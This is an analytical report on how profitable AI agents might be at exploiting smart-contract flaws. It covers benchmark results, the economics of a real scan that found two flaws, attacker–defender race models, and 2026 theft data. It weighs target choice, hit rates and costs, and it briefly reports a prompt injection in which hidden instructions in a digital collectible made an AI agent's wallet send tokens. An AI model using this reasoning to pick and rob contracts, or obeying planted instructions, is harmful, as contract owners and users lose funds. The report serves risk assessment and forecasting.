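The first SCONE-bench results, from December 2025, are an outdated measure of ability, but they come with a clear explanation of what such a test leaves out. Xiao and colleagues ran ten models on 405 contracts that people had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Together, the models exploited 207 of them and took $550.1 million.

Most of those thefts happened before the models' training ended. The total was much smaller for the 34 contracts robbed after the cut-offs, of which Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19, for at most $4.6 million. Flaws in two of those contracts made up 92% of that, which leaves about $370,000 for the other 17, an average of roughly $22,000.

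Xiao and colleagues write that they cannot determine the profit from these attacks because they selected contracts already known to be vulnerable. A real attacker doesn't know which contracts are faulty and must also pay to search the sound ones. GPT-5.5 cost only $2.39 per contract in CyberChainBench, but every contract there had a flaw and the agent knew where it was.

Because of the same selection, simulated revenue should not be read as a market share. People had already found those flaws and taken the money, and the test doesn't show how many the model would have found first. This limits what can be concluded from Mythos Preview's $35 million, which is 23% of the $152 million in losses that CertiK attributes to code flaws in the first half of 2026.

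Skill with difficult code does not necessarily lead attackers to richer targets. In 48 thefts from 2025, Xiao and colleagues found almost no correlation between a contract's complexity and the amount stolen, which depended mainly on the value of the assets the contract held.

### A scan for unknown flaws

Xiao and colleagues' second experiment does include the cost of searching. They used a series of filters to choose 2,849 contracts with no known flaws. On 3 October 2025 they ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 once each on these contracts, again on a copy of the blockchain.

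| Filter | Contracts left |
|---|---|
| Created on BNB Smart Chain between 1 April and 1 October 2025 | 9,437,874 |
| Follows the usual standard for tokens | 73,542 |
| Someone traded the token in September | 39,000 |
| Source code is public | 23,500 |
| At least $1,000 available in trading pools | 2,849 |

Both models found the same two flaws, worth $3,694 together. In one contract, a function meant to estimate a user's rewards actually credited the user with tokens. The other contract let anyone collect trading fees if the token's creator had not named a recipient.

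GPT-5's scan cost $3,476, leaving a profit of $218, or $109 per flaw. GPT-5 was the cheaper of the two models, so running both scans would have cost more than $6,952 to find the same two flaws, and would have lost money. The $218 doesn't account for labour, servers or laundering.

Two flaws are too few to establish whether such a scan usually makes money. If flaws turn up independently, finding two is compatible with a true average of 0.24 to 7.2 per scan of this size (a 95% interval). At this scan's average of $1,847 per flaw, expected revenue would be between about $450 and $13,300, while the cost would still be $3,476. Even if the true average is exactly two, about one scan in seven would find nothing.

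The value of each flaw is just as uncertain. The faulty rewards function was worth about $2,500 in October, but Xiao and colleagues estimate that it would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June, when the token's trading pools held more money. At that value, the scan would have earned almost six times its cost.

The filters also limit the result to new tokens on one blockchain. They leave out older contracts, including any that their developers have abandoned, and contracts without public source code, which account for 21% of the thefts in CyberChainBench. The median profit from a theft in CyberChainBench was $49,000, far more than either flaw in the scan was worth. A scan of old lending contracts might earn much more per flaw, or it might earn little because others had already exploited them.

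Costs should fall, since Xiao and colleagues found that the amount of text a model processes to produce a successful exploit dropped by 70.2% over four generations of Claude models. If the cost of the scan fell by as much, the same two flaws would leave a profit of about $2,660 instead of $218. This assumes that nobody else uses the cheaper model to exploit the flaws first.

### Rivals found both flaws

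Other people found both flaws at about the same time. While Xiao and colleagues were arranging to rescue the funds at risk from the rewards function, an anonymous white hat recovered the money and returned it to its owners. Xiao and colleagues could not contact the developer of the second contract. Four days after the agent found that contract's flaw, an attacker used it to take about $1,000.

If the agent had stolen the money for real, it would have taken $3,694. Another thief would have taken about $1,000 of that within days anyway, so the agent would have added about $2,700 to total theft. A slower agent would have earned nothing.

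Two rediscoveries out of two is a much higher rate than the 5.7% to 20% a year that researchers have estimated for ordinary software, but with so few cases, the true rate could be as low as about 16%. Xiao and colleagues describe both finders as independent. The flaws were also simple ones in public code, which are probably the easiest kind to rediscover.

Fewer people may have examined code that is harder to understand. zkSecurity, a company that audits cryptography, writes that systems based on zero-knowledge proofs (which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it) used to have "accidental shelter" because few attackers could understand them. The first two known exploits of such systems in live use happened in 2026. One system lost its money. White hats used the other exploit to rescue about $1.5 million, so even here a new attacker has to compete with people trying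 to protect the funds.

The evidence on how long flaws stay open before a theft is mixed. In *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, Gervais and Zhou (2025) replayed past thefts at earlier and earlier dates to find when each contract first became vulnerable. Of 18 flaws they could date, nine had been open for more than 24 days before the theft, and three for less than an hour. Those thefts date from 2021 to 2025, so flaws may stay open for less time now that more people have AI agents.

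The paper's summary overstates how much delay reduced the agent's chance of success. It gives a chance of 86% to 89% for an immediate start and 6% to 21% for a start one week late. The first range covers only whether the agent finishes in time, while the second also includes whether it produces a working exploit. When both figures include both conditions, the best model's chance falls by a little over half, from 46.5% with an immediate start to 21.0% with a week's delay.

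### When attack and defence pay

Gervais and Zhou measured these times with A1, a system that gives a language model tools for reading contracts and testing exploits. The model gets up to five attempts and sees why each one failed. They tried six models on 36 past thefts. At least one model succeeded in 26 cases, for a combined $9.33 million, of which $8.59 million came from a single contract. The models date from early to mid 2025, but the accompanying economic argument does not depend on how capable they are.

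Suppose an attacker and a defender each scan every new contract, and each has an equal chance of reaching a flaw first. The attacker takes V, the value at risk, and the defender earns a reward of b × V for reporting the flaw. If a share ρ of contracts is exploitable and a scan costs c, the expected profits per scan are:

attacker: ρ × V ÷ 2 − c

defender: ρ × b × V ÷ 2 − c

Gervais and Zhou use a cost of $3, one exploitable contract in 1,000, and a reward of 10%. The attacker then breaks even when V is $6,000, and the defender when V is $60,000. They assumed the rate of one in 1,000, but the later scan by Xiao and colleagues found a similar rate, two in 2,849.

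The $6,000 threshold is somewhat too low even for their own system. Its best model cost $3.59 per run on average and succeeded in 54.2% of runs. If both sides succeed independently at that rate, the attacker gets the money in about 39.5% of races and breaks even at roughly $9,100. More rivals raise the threshold further. With ten equally fast scanners that never miss a flaw, the attacker wins one race in ten, and V has to reach $30,000 to break even, even at a cost of $3.

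The same reasoning makes the October 2025 scan look much less profitable. The scan cost $3,476, or $1,738 for each of the two flaws GPT-5 found. Against one equally good rival, GPT-5 would win only one of the two races on average, earning about $1,847.

The tenfold disadvantage for defenders applies to outsiders who work for rewards. A project that scans its own contract before publishing it has no race to win and protects the full value. If a thief would otherwise be certain to find the flaw, and fixing it costs nothing, the project breaks even at:

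c ÷ ρ = $3 ÷ 0.001 = $3,000

That is half the attacker's threshold. The advantage disappears when the owner doesn't bear the loss, or when a contract no longer has an owner. So if agents change who gets robbed, the change should appear first in small and abandoned contracts.

### More thefts in 2026, but not more money

The 2026 record appears at first to fit this expectation. In Frances's data, incidents from January to October rose from 120 to 325, while the total excluding Binance barely changed.

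Before the Binance theft, Haseeb Qureshi, managing partner of the crypto investment firm Dragonfly, concluded that fears of a wave of AI hacking were a "false alarm". According to LCX, his reasons were that thieves were taking less money per month than before, even counting April's large thefts, and that the median theft was getting smaller each year. Frances's data are consistent with the first point, since thieves had taken $2.24 billion by the end of September, compared with $2.48 billion a year earlier.

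However, small thefts could surge while the total stayed flat. If each of the 205 additional incidents took $500,000, they would add about $103 million, or 4% of the 2026 total without Binance. One large theft more or less would hide that increase. Qureshi's figures are good evidence that AI had not caused a wave of enormous thefts, but attackers could still have been using it widely on small and abandoned contracts.

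Some security researchers believe that attackers are doing this. Stephen Ajayi of Hacken told DL News that his company sees identical exploit attempts on many contracts at once, and that attackers now probe thousands of contracts within minutes. This is strong evidence of automation but weaker evidence of AI, because an ordinary script can repeat an attack once someone has found the flaw.

Better detection could produce the same pattern of more incidents, smaller typical losses and an almost unchanged total. Protos points out that AI tools help attackers, but they also help researchers pick noteworthy transactions out of blockchain data. There are many small thefts to find, and a security researcher quoted in Protos' *Crypto survived cybersecurity awareness month… just* says that many victims' losses "get no post mortem and no tweet from the team".

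Most lists do not show the large increase we would expect if thefts had really almost tripled. This table converts each list's counts to a monthly rate.

| List | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefiLlama, January to October | 12 | 33 | +171% |
| TRM Labs, 2026 to June | about 12.5 | 34.5 | +176% |
| CertiK, 2026 to June | about 53 | 57 | +9% |
| Beyer, 2026 to 27 March | 4.9 | 5.3 | +8% |

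CertiK recorded by far the most incidents in 2025, and its count barely rose in 2026. It may already have been finding small thefts that the other trackers only began to list in 2026. Or code exploits may have increased while phishing, which CertiK also counts, declined. Beyer's data end too early to show which explanation is right. CryptoPotato reports that Blockaid's monthly count rose from 18 in January to 57 in June, so most of the increase came after Beyer stopped counting.

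Improved detection probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Thefts above Protos' $100,000 cut-off are harder to miss, and its list had 38 incidents for the first three months of 2026 and another 30 before the end of April. The most plausible explanation is a mix of more attacks and better records, but the published counts aren't good enough to show how much each contributed.

### Manuel Aráoz's warning

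Manuel Aráoz, a co-founder of OpenZeppelin, was far more alarmed. In May 2026 he was advising friends and family to withdraw their money from even the largest lending projects, such as Aave, according to The Block's *OpenZeppelin founder says he now considers 'all of DeFi' unsafe*. He called coding agents "superhuman at finding vulnerabilities" and argued, as quoted by Gizmodo, that attackers "need just one exploit to steal funds".

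OpenZeppelin distanced itself from the warning and called the threat real but manageable, according to The Defiant's *OpenZeppelin Pushes Back After Ex-CTO Declares All of DeFi Unsafe*. The company sells security services to DeFi projects, so it has an interest in their survival.

The losses before the warning do little to support it. Thieves took $635 million in April, but $577 million of that came from Drift and Kelp DAO, and Protos notes that neither theft exploited a smart contract. The test results are better evidence for Aráoz. An agent that can reproduce all 12 of the year's reported thefts in a test might also find flaws in a large project that human auditors have missed.

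Large projects have also had more scrutiny than most of the contracts in these tests. CoinGecko, a crypto data company, counted 245 attacks from January 2025 to July 2026, of which 147 hit audited platforms, according to CryptoPotato's *Crypto Lost $3.63B to Exploits Since 2025*. About 11% of those 147 exploited a contract flaw that the audit was supposed to cover. These cases still caused $396 million in losses, so audited code is far from safe, but they were a small minority of attacks in a period when capable agents were already available.

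### What would tell the explanations apart

The three accounts predict different things about thefts that researchers could check.

| Evidence | AI used on small contracts | Better detection | Aráoz's warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching 2025 again with 2026 tools | Finds few missed thefts | Finds many missed thefts | Finds few missed thefts |
| Age of flaws when thieves use them | Rises at small projects | Stays the same | Rises at large projects too |
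| New code exploits at large, audited projects | Stay rare | Stay rare | Become common |

The first check would be the most useful. Blockchain records are permanent, so a tracker could run the same detection program on both years and count every theft above a fixed amount, such as $100,000. If this recount raised the 2025 total from 120 to around 300, better detection would explain most of the apparent increase.

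For the second, researchers could replay each exploit at earlier dates, as Gervais and Zhou did. The little available evidence does not suggest that abandoned contracts are the main cause. Blockaid counted about five attacks on outdated contracts in May and June 2026, compared with 57 attacks of all kinds in June alone. But Blockaid may define outdated contracts narrowly, and a contract can be small and poorly defended without being old.

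It is too early to judge Aráoz's prediction. Attackers who find a serious flaw in Aave have a strong incentive to exploit it at once, so each month without such a theft is slight evidence against the prediction. That evidence is weaker if only a few people have access to the strongest models, or if the projects are using those models to fix their own code first.

Even with a clear answer, forecasters would lack information about what an agent could earn by itself. A person who uses AI to find a flaw, then plans the theft, sells the tokens and launders the money, leaves much the same entry in a tracker as an agent that did all of it alone. To tell the two apart, investigators would need evidence from outside the blockchain, such as a seized computer or a model provider's logs.

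## A worked estimate for one agent

Since investigators can't yet tell which thefts agents carried out alone, a forecaster has to estimate an agent's earnings indirectly, either by narrowing down the theft total or by scaling up the results of examining individual contracts. The figures below illustrate both methods and are not a forecast. They assume an agent that can exploit flaws in smart contracts but can't deceive people or break into a company's computers.

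### Down from the total

Frances puts thefts from January to October 2026 at $8.74 billion, or $2.38 billion without Binance. The larger total depends on who valued the stolen tokens. According to The National's *How a $6 billion hack became the world's biggest crypto theft* (2026), Chainalysis valued the Binance theft at $5.912 billion, about $450 million less than DefiLlama did. This difference doesn't affect the estimate for this agent, because the thieves seem to have got in through an engineer's laptop, which puts the whole theft out of scope.

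The next step is to keep only the code exploits. BeInCrypto's *Hacken's Q1 2026 Report Shows Where Web3 Security is Still Lacking* (2026) reports $86.2 million in losses from 28 exploits in the first quarter. Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security and Compliance Report* (2026) reports $87.7 million from 44 exploits in the second. CertiK's total for the same six months is 13% lower than these two figures combined, although it includes almost three times as many incidents.

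The Liquid Network and Tectonic thefts dominate the third quarter. In the Tectonic theft, an attacker drove up the price of Tectonic's thinly traded token and borrowed $120.4 million against it, according to The Block's *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback* (2026). For the quarter's other code exploits, the table uses the average of the first two quarters as an estimate. October's figure is the sum of 22 DefiLlama entries for flaws in contracts, bridges, price feeds and voting rules.

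| Period | Code exploits | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $86.2 million | BeInCrypto |
| April to June | $87.7 million | Hacken |
| July to September, Liquid Network | $320 million | Frances |
| July to September, Tectonic | $120.4 million | The Block |
| July to September, all others | $87 million | Assumption |
| October | $18.2 million | DefiLlama |
| Sum | $719.5 million | |

The sum leaves out the Coldcard thefts, because that flaw was in a device and not in a contract.

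A forecaster who relied on trackers' labels could get this step badly wrong. CertiK's *Security Dashboard* (2026) shows $6.41 billion under "Exploit" for October. That figure must include the Binance theft, because no other theft that month came close to that size. DefiLlama lists a $40 million theft from the exchange Mercado Bitcoin under "Protocol Logic", although the attackers had compromised one of the company's systems and the technique is unknown.

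Taking each period's figures from one source avoids most duplicates, but some can remain. Hacken first counted the $285 million Drift theft in the first quarter and later moved it to the second, so adding the original first-quarter total to the second-quarter total would count Drift twice. Drift is out of scope here, but one of the code exploits Hacken lists needs a correction. Hacken uses the $15 million loss stated by a trading bot's operator, but the independently verified loss is about $7.5 million.

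Returned funds matter much more. The Liquid Network attackers kept bitcoin worth about $47 million. After the Tectonic theft, the operators of Cronos, the blockchain it runs on, restored the ledger to its state before the attack. That reversed about $111.2 million, but $9.19 million had already left Cronos. For the other thefts, the calculation deducts 7%, the share of stolen funds that Global Ledger says went back to victims in 2025. This may be too much, because Liquid Network and Tectonic account for about $384 million of the $387 million that Hacken records as returned or reversed in the third quarter. Other victims apparently got very little back.

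The final deduction, 25% for falling prices, selling costs and laundering, is a guess.

| Step | Amount | Without the largest theft | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All thefts | $8,740 million | $2,380 million | Data |
| Only code exploits | $720 million | $400 million | Data, except for $87 million |
| Correct the overstated entry | $712 million | $392 million | Data |
| Subtract returns | $309 million | $262 million | Data for two thefts, 7% assumed for the rest |
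| Subtract another 25% | $232 million | $196 million | Assumption |

The Binance theft is the largest in the first row, and the Liquid Network theft is the largest in the others. The Liquid Network theft makes up 44% of the value of the code exploits at the time of theft, but 15% of the final figure, because the attackers returned most of the bitcoin.

Hacken's third-quarter total of $1.18 billion lets us put limits on the $87 million assumption. Subtracting the Bitget, Liquid Network and Tectonic thefts leaves about $350 million for all other thefts combined, whatever the method. The final figure would be about $170 million if none of that came from code exploits and about $415 million if all of it did.

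### No percentage for the last step

The $232 million is what all the attackers who exploited code might have kept in total. Estimating one agent's earnings requires assuming a share of that total, and the obvious ways of choosing the share don't work.

Nobody knows how many attackers there were, and an equal split of the money would give each of them $11.6 million if there were 20 but $116,000 if there were 2,000. Test scores can't be used to estimate one agent's share either, because the models in those tests received contracts already known to be faulty and had no rivals.

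One per cent of the corrected total is $2.3 million, but the 1% is as much of a guess as it was before the corrections. Even a share that was right for 2026 might not hold in another year, when the number of attackers could be different.

### Up from a single scan

The other route starts with the contracts an agent examines:

net earnings = N × h × v × f × r − N × c

The agent examines N contracts at a cost of c each and finds a flaw it can exploit in a share h of them. A success is worth v on average, and f is the chance that the agent reaches the money before anyone else. The agent can keep and spend a share r of what it takes.

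The scan by Xiao and colleagues provides four of these inputs. GPT-5 examined 2,849 contracts at an average cost of $1.22 and found two flaws worth $1,847 on average, so h is about 0.07%. If the agent always arrives first and keeps everything, f and r are both 1:

$3,694 − $3,476 = $218

If rivals get there first half the time, f is 0.5:

$1,847 − $3,476 = −$1,629

The 0.5 is an assumption, but its exact value hardly matters because the scan breaks even only if f × r is at least 0.94. Losing 6% of the money to rivals, freezes and laundering combined would remove the profit.

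The share r should differ from the one in the top-down calculation. In the simulation, the agent had already sold the tokens it took, so v includes the effect of the sale on the price, and deducting that again would count it twice. The remaining deductions are mainly for freezes, laundering and later price changes. Someone can also steal from the agent. Hacken describes a case from May 2026 in which an attacker hid instructions in a digital collectible and got an AI agent's wallet to send tokens worth about $174,000. The attacker returned them minutes later.

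With only two finds, the hit rate is very uncertain. The range of 0.24 to 7.2 finds per scan corresponds to a true rate of about 0.008% to 0.25%.

Measuring the hit rate to within about 20% would take roughly 100 finds, which would mean examining more than 140,000 contracts at the scan's hit rate. Even without the requirement for $1,000 in trading pools, the filters would have left only 23,500 contracts, enough for 16 or 17 finds at the same rate.

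### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps r at 1. The lower cost is based on the assumption that the 70.2% fall in computing per successful exploit applies to the whole scan, even though most of the money went on searches that found nothing.

| Change | Net with f = 1 | Net with f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $218 | −$1,629 |
| Cost per contract falls by 70.2% | $2,660 | $810 |
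| Hit rate at the low end of its range | −$3,030 | −$3,250 |
| Hit rate at the high end | $9,870 | $3,200 |
| First flaw worth $19,000, as in June 2025 | $16,700 | $6,600 |

Cheaper scanning can save at most $3,476, the full cost of the scan. Gains from a higher hit rate or a higher value per success aren't capped this way, and doubling either has the same effect because the formula multiplies them. Value probably matters most in practice because it varies enormously between targets. DefiLlama's 22 code exploits for October range from 70 cents to $4.75 million, with a median of about $229,000. For any one kind of target, though, the hit rate may be harder to measure than the value.

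Combining that median with the scan's hit rate would be a mistake. Two finds at $229,000 each would turn the $218 profit into about $455,000, but the hit rate comes from new tokens with little money behind them, while the median comes from thefts that somebody noticed and listed. People have probably examined richer contracts more carefully, so flaws in them should be harder to find.

The agent can't make up for a thin margin simply by scanning more, because the 2,849 contracts came from six months of new tokens, or only about 475 a month. To have $2,000 a month left for a server after scanning costs, the agent would need to take in an average of $5.43 per contract scanned. The scan brought in $1.30 per contract, about a quarter of that, before any losses to rivals. Older contracts and other blockchains would add targets, but their hit rates and values could be quite different.

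### Why the 2025 inputs are out of date

The scan's inputs come from two 2025 models, each given one attempt per contract. Newer models should find flaws that those models missed, which would raise h, and should need less computing. Xiao and colleagues also expected attackers to save money by skipping contracts unlikely to have flaws.

However, developers and rival attackers can use the same models, which lowers h and f. Multiplying the old result by a measure of model improvement would therefore be unreliable, even if the measure were accurate. Repeating the scan with a current model on current contracts would be better.

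### Why the two routes disagree

Taking 1% of the total gives an estimate of $2.3 million over ten months. The scan made $218 or lost $1,629, depending on f. Most of the difference comes from which contracts are targeted. An agent would have to exploit about 1,250 flaws worth $1,847 each to take $2.3 million. At the scan's hit rate, finding that many would mean examining about 1.8 million contracts, more than 600 times as many as passed the scan's filters.

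The 1% guess looks less far-fetched if the agent steals from larger targets. At October's median of $229,000, about 15 thefts would be enough after the same deductions. That is one or two a month, and DefiLlama listed 22 code exploits for October alone. The guess therefore implies that the agent can regularly beat other attackers to contracts of that size. Evaluators can test at least part of this by measuring how often the agent finds unknown flaws in such contracts and how long it takes.

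Costs explain another part of the gap, because the scan's budget also paid for 2,847 searches that found nothing.

### Choosing a reference class

Reference-class forecasting means predicting a new case from the results of similar past cases. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed it in 1979 because planners tend to judge a project by its own details and ignore how comparable projects turned out. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, later developed it into a procedure in which the forecaster chooses a class of similar projects, finds the distribution of their results and decides where the new project belongs in it. The class must be large enough to give a statistically meaningful distribution but narrow enough that its members resemble the new case.

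Kahneman's best-known example is a school curriculum that he and his colleagues expected to finish in about two years. One of them then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. Their project took eight. The comparison was useful partly because the colleague knew about the teams that had failed, whereas lists of crypto thefts leave out failed attempts.

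The most relevant reference class for an agent's earnings would be earlier attempts by agents acting alone, but there are no confirmed cases. Hacken found no exploit in the second quarter of 2026 that forensic evidence linked to AI tools, even as an aid to a human attacker. Human thefts are a much larger class, but their results depend on human skills and costs.

Past thefts from similar contracts can help estimate v, and past freezes and returns can help estimate r, since an issuer can freeze stolen stablecoins whether a person or an agent took them. The hit rate and the cost depend on the agent, so they need direct tests. Estimating f requires both past data and direct tests, because it depends on the speed of both the agent and its rivals.

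### What a forecast should state

A published forecast should label each input as a measurement or a guess. It should also specify the following, since each can change the estimate severalfold or turn a profit into a loss.

| What to state | Example of the difference it makes |
|---|---|
| Scope | Thefts to October 2026 total $8.74 billion, but code exploits only about $720 million |
| Valuation date | One flaw in the scan was worth about $2,500 in October 2025 and nearly $19,000 in June |
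| Treatment of returns | The Tectonic attacker borrowed $120.4 million, but only $9.19 million left the blockchain |
| Mean and median | October's code exploits have a mean of about $830,000 and a median of about $229,000 |
| Number of agents | Ten copies that find the same two flaws pay $34,760 for scans and take at most $3,694 |
| Rivals' response | Lowering f from 1 to 0.5 turns a $218 profit into a $1,629 loss |
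| Period | Code exploits took about $18 million in October, but two thefts took $440 million in eight days from 30 August |

A forecast for a whole year should use the average f over that year, which includes the effect of rivals' responses, rather than its value just after a new model appears.
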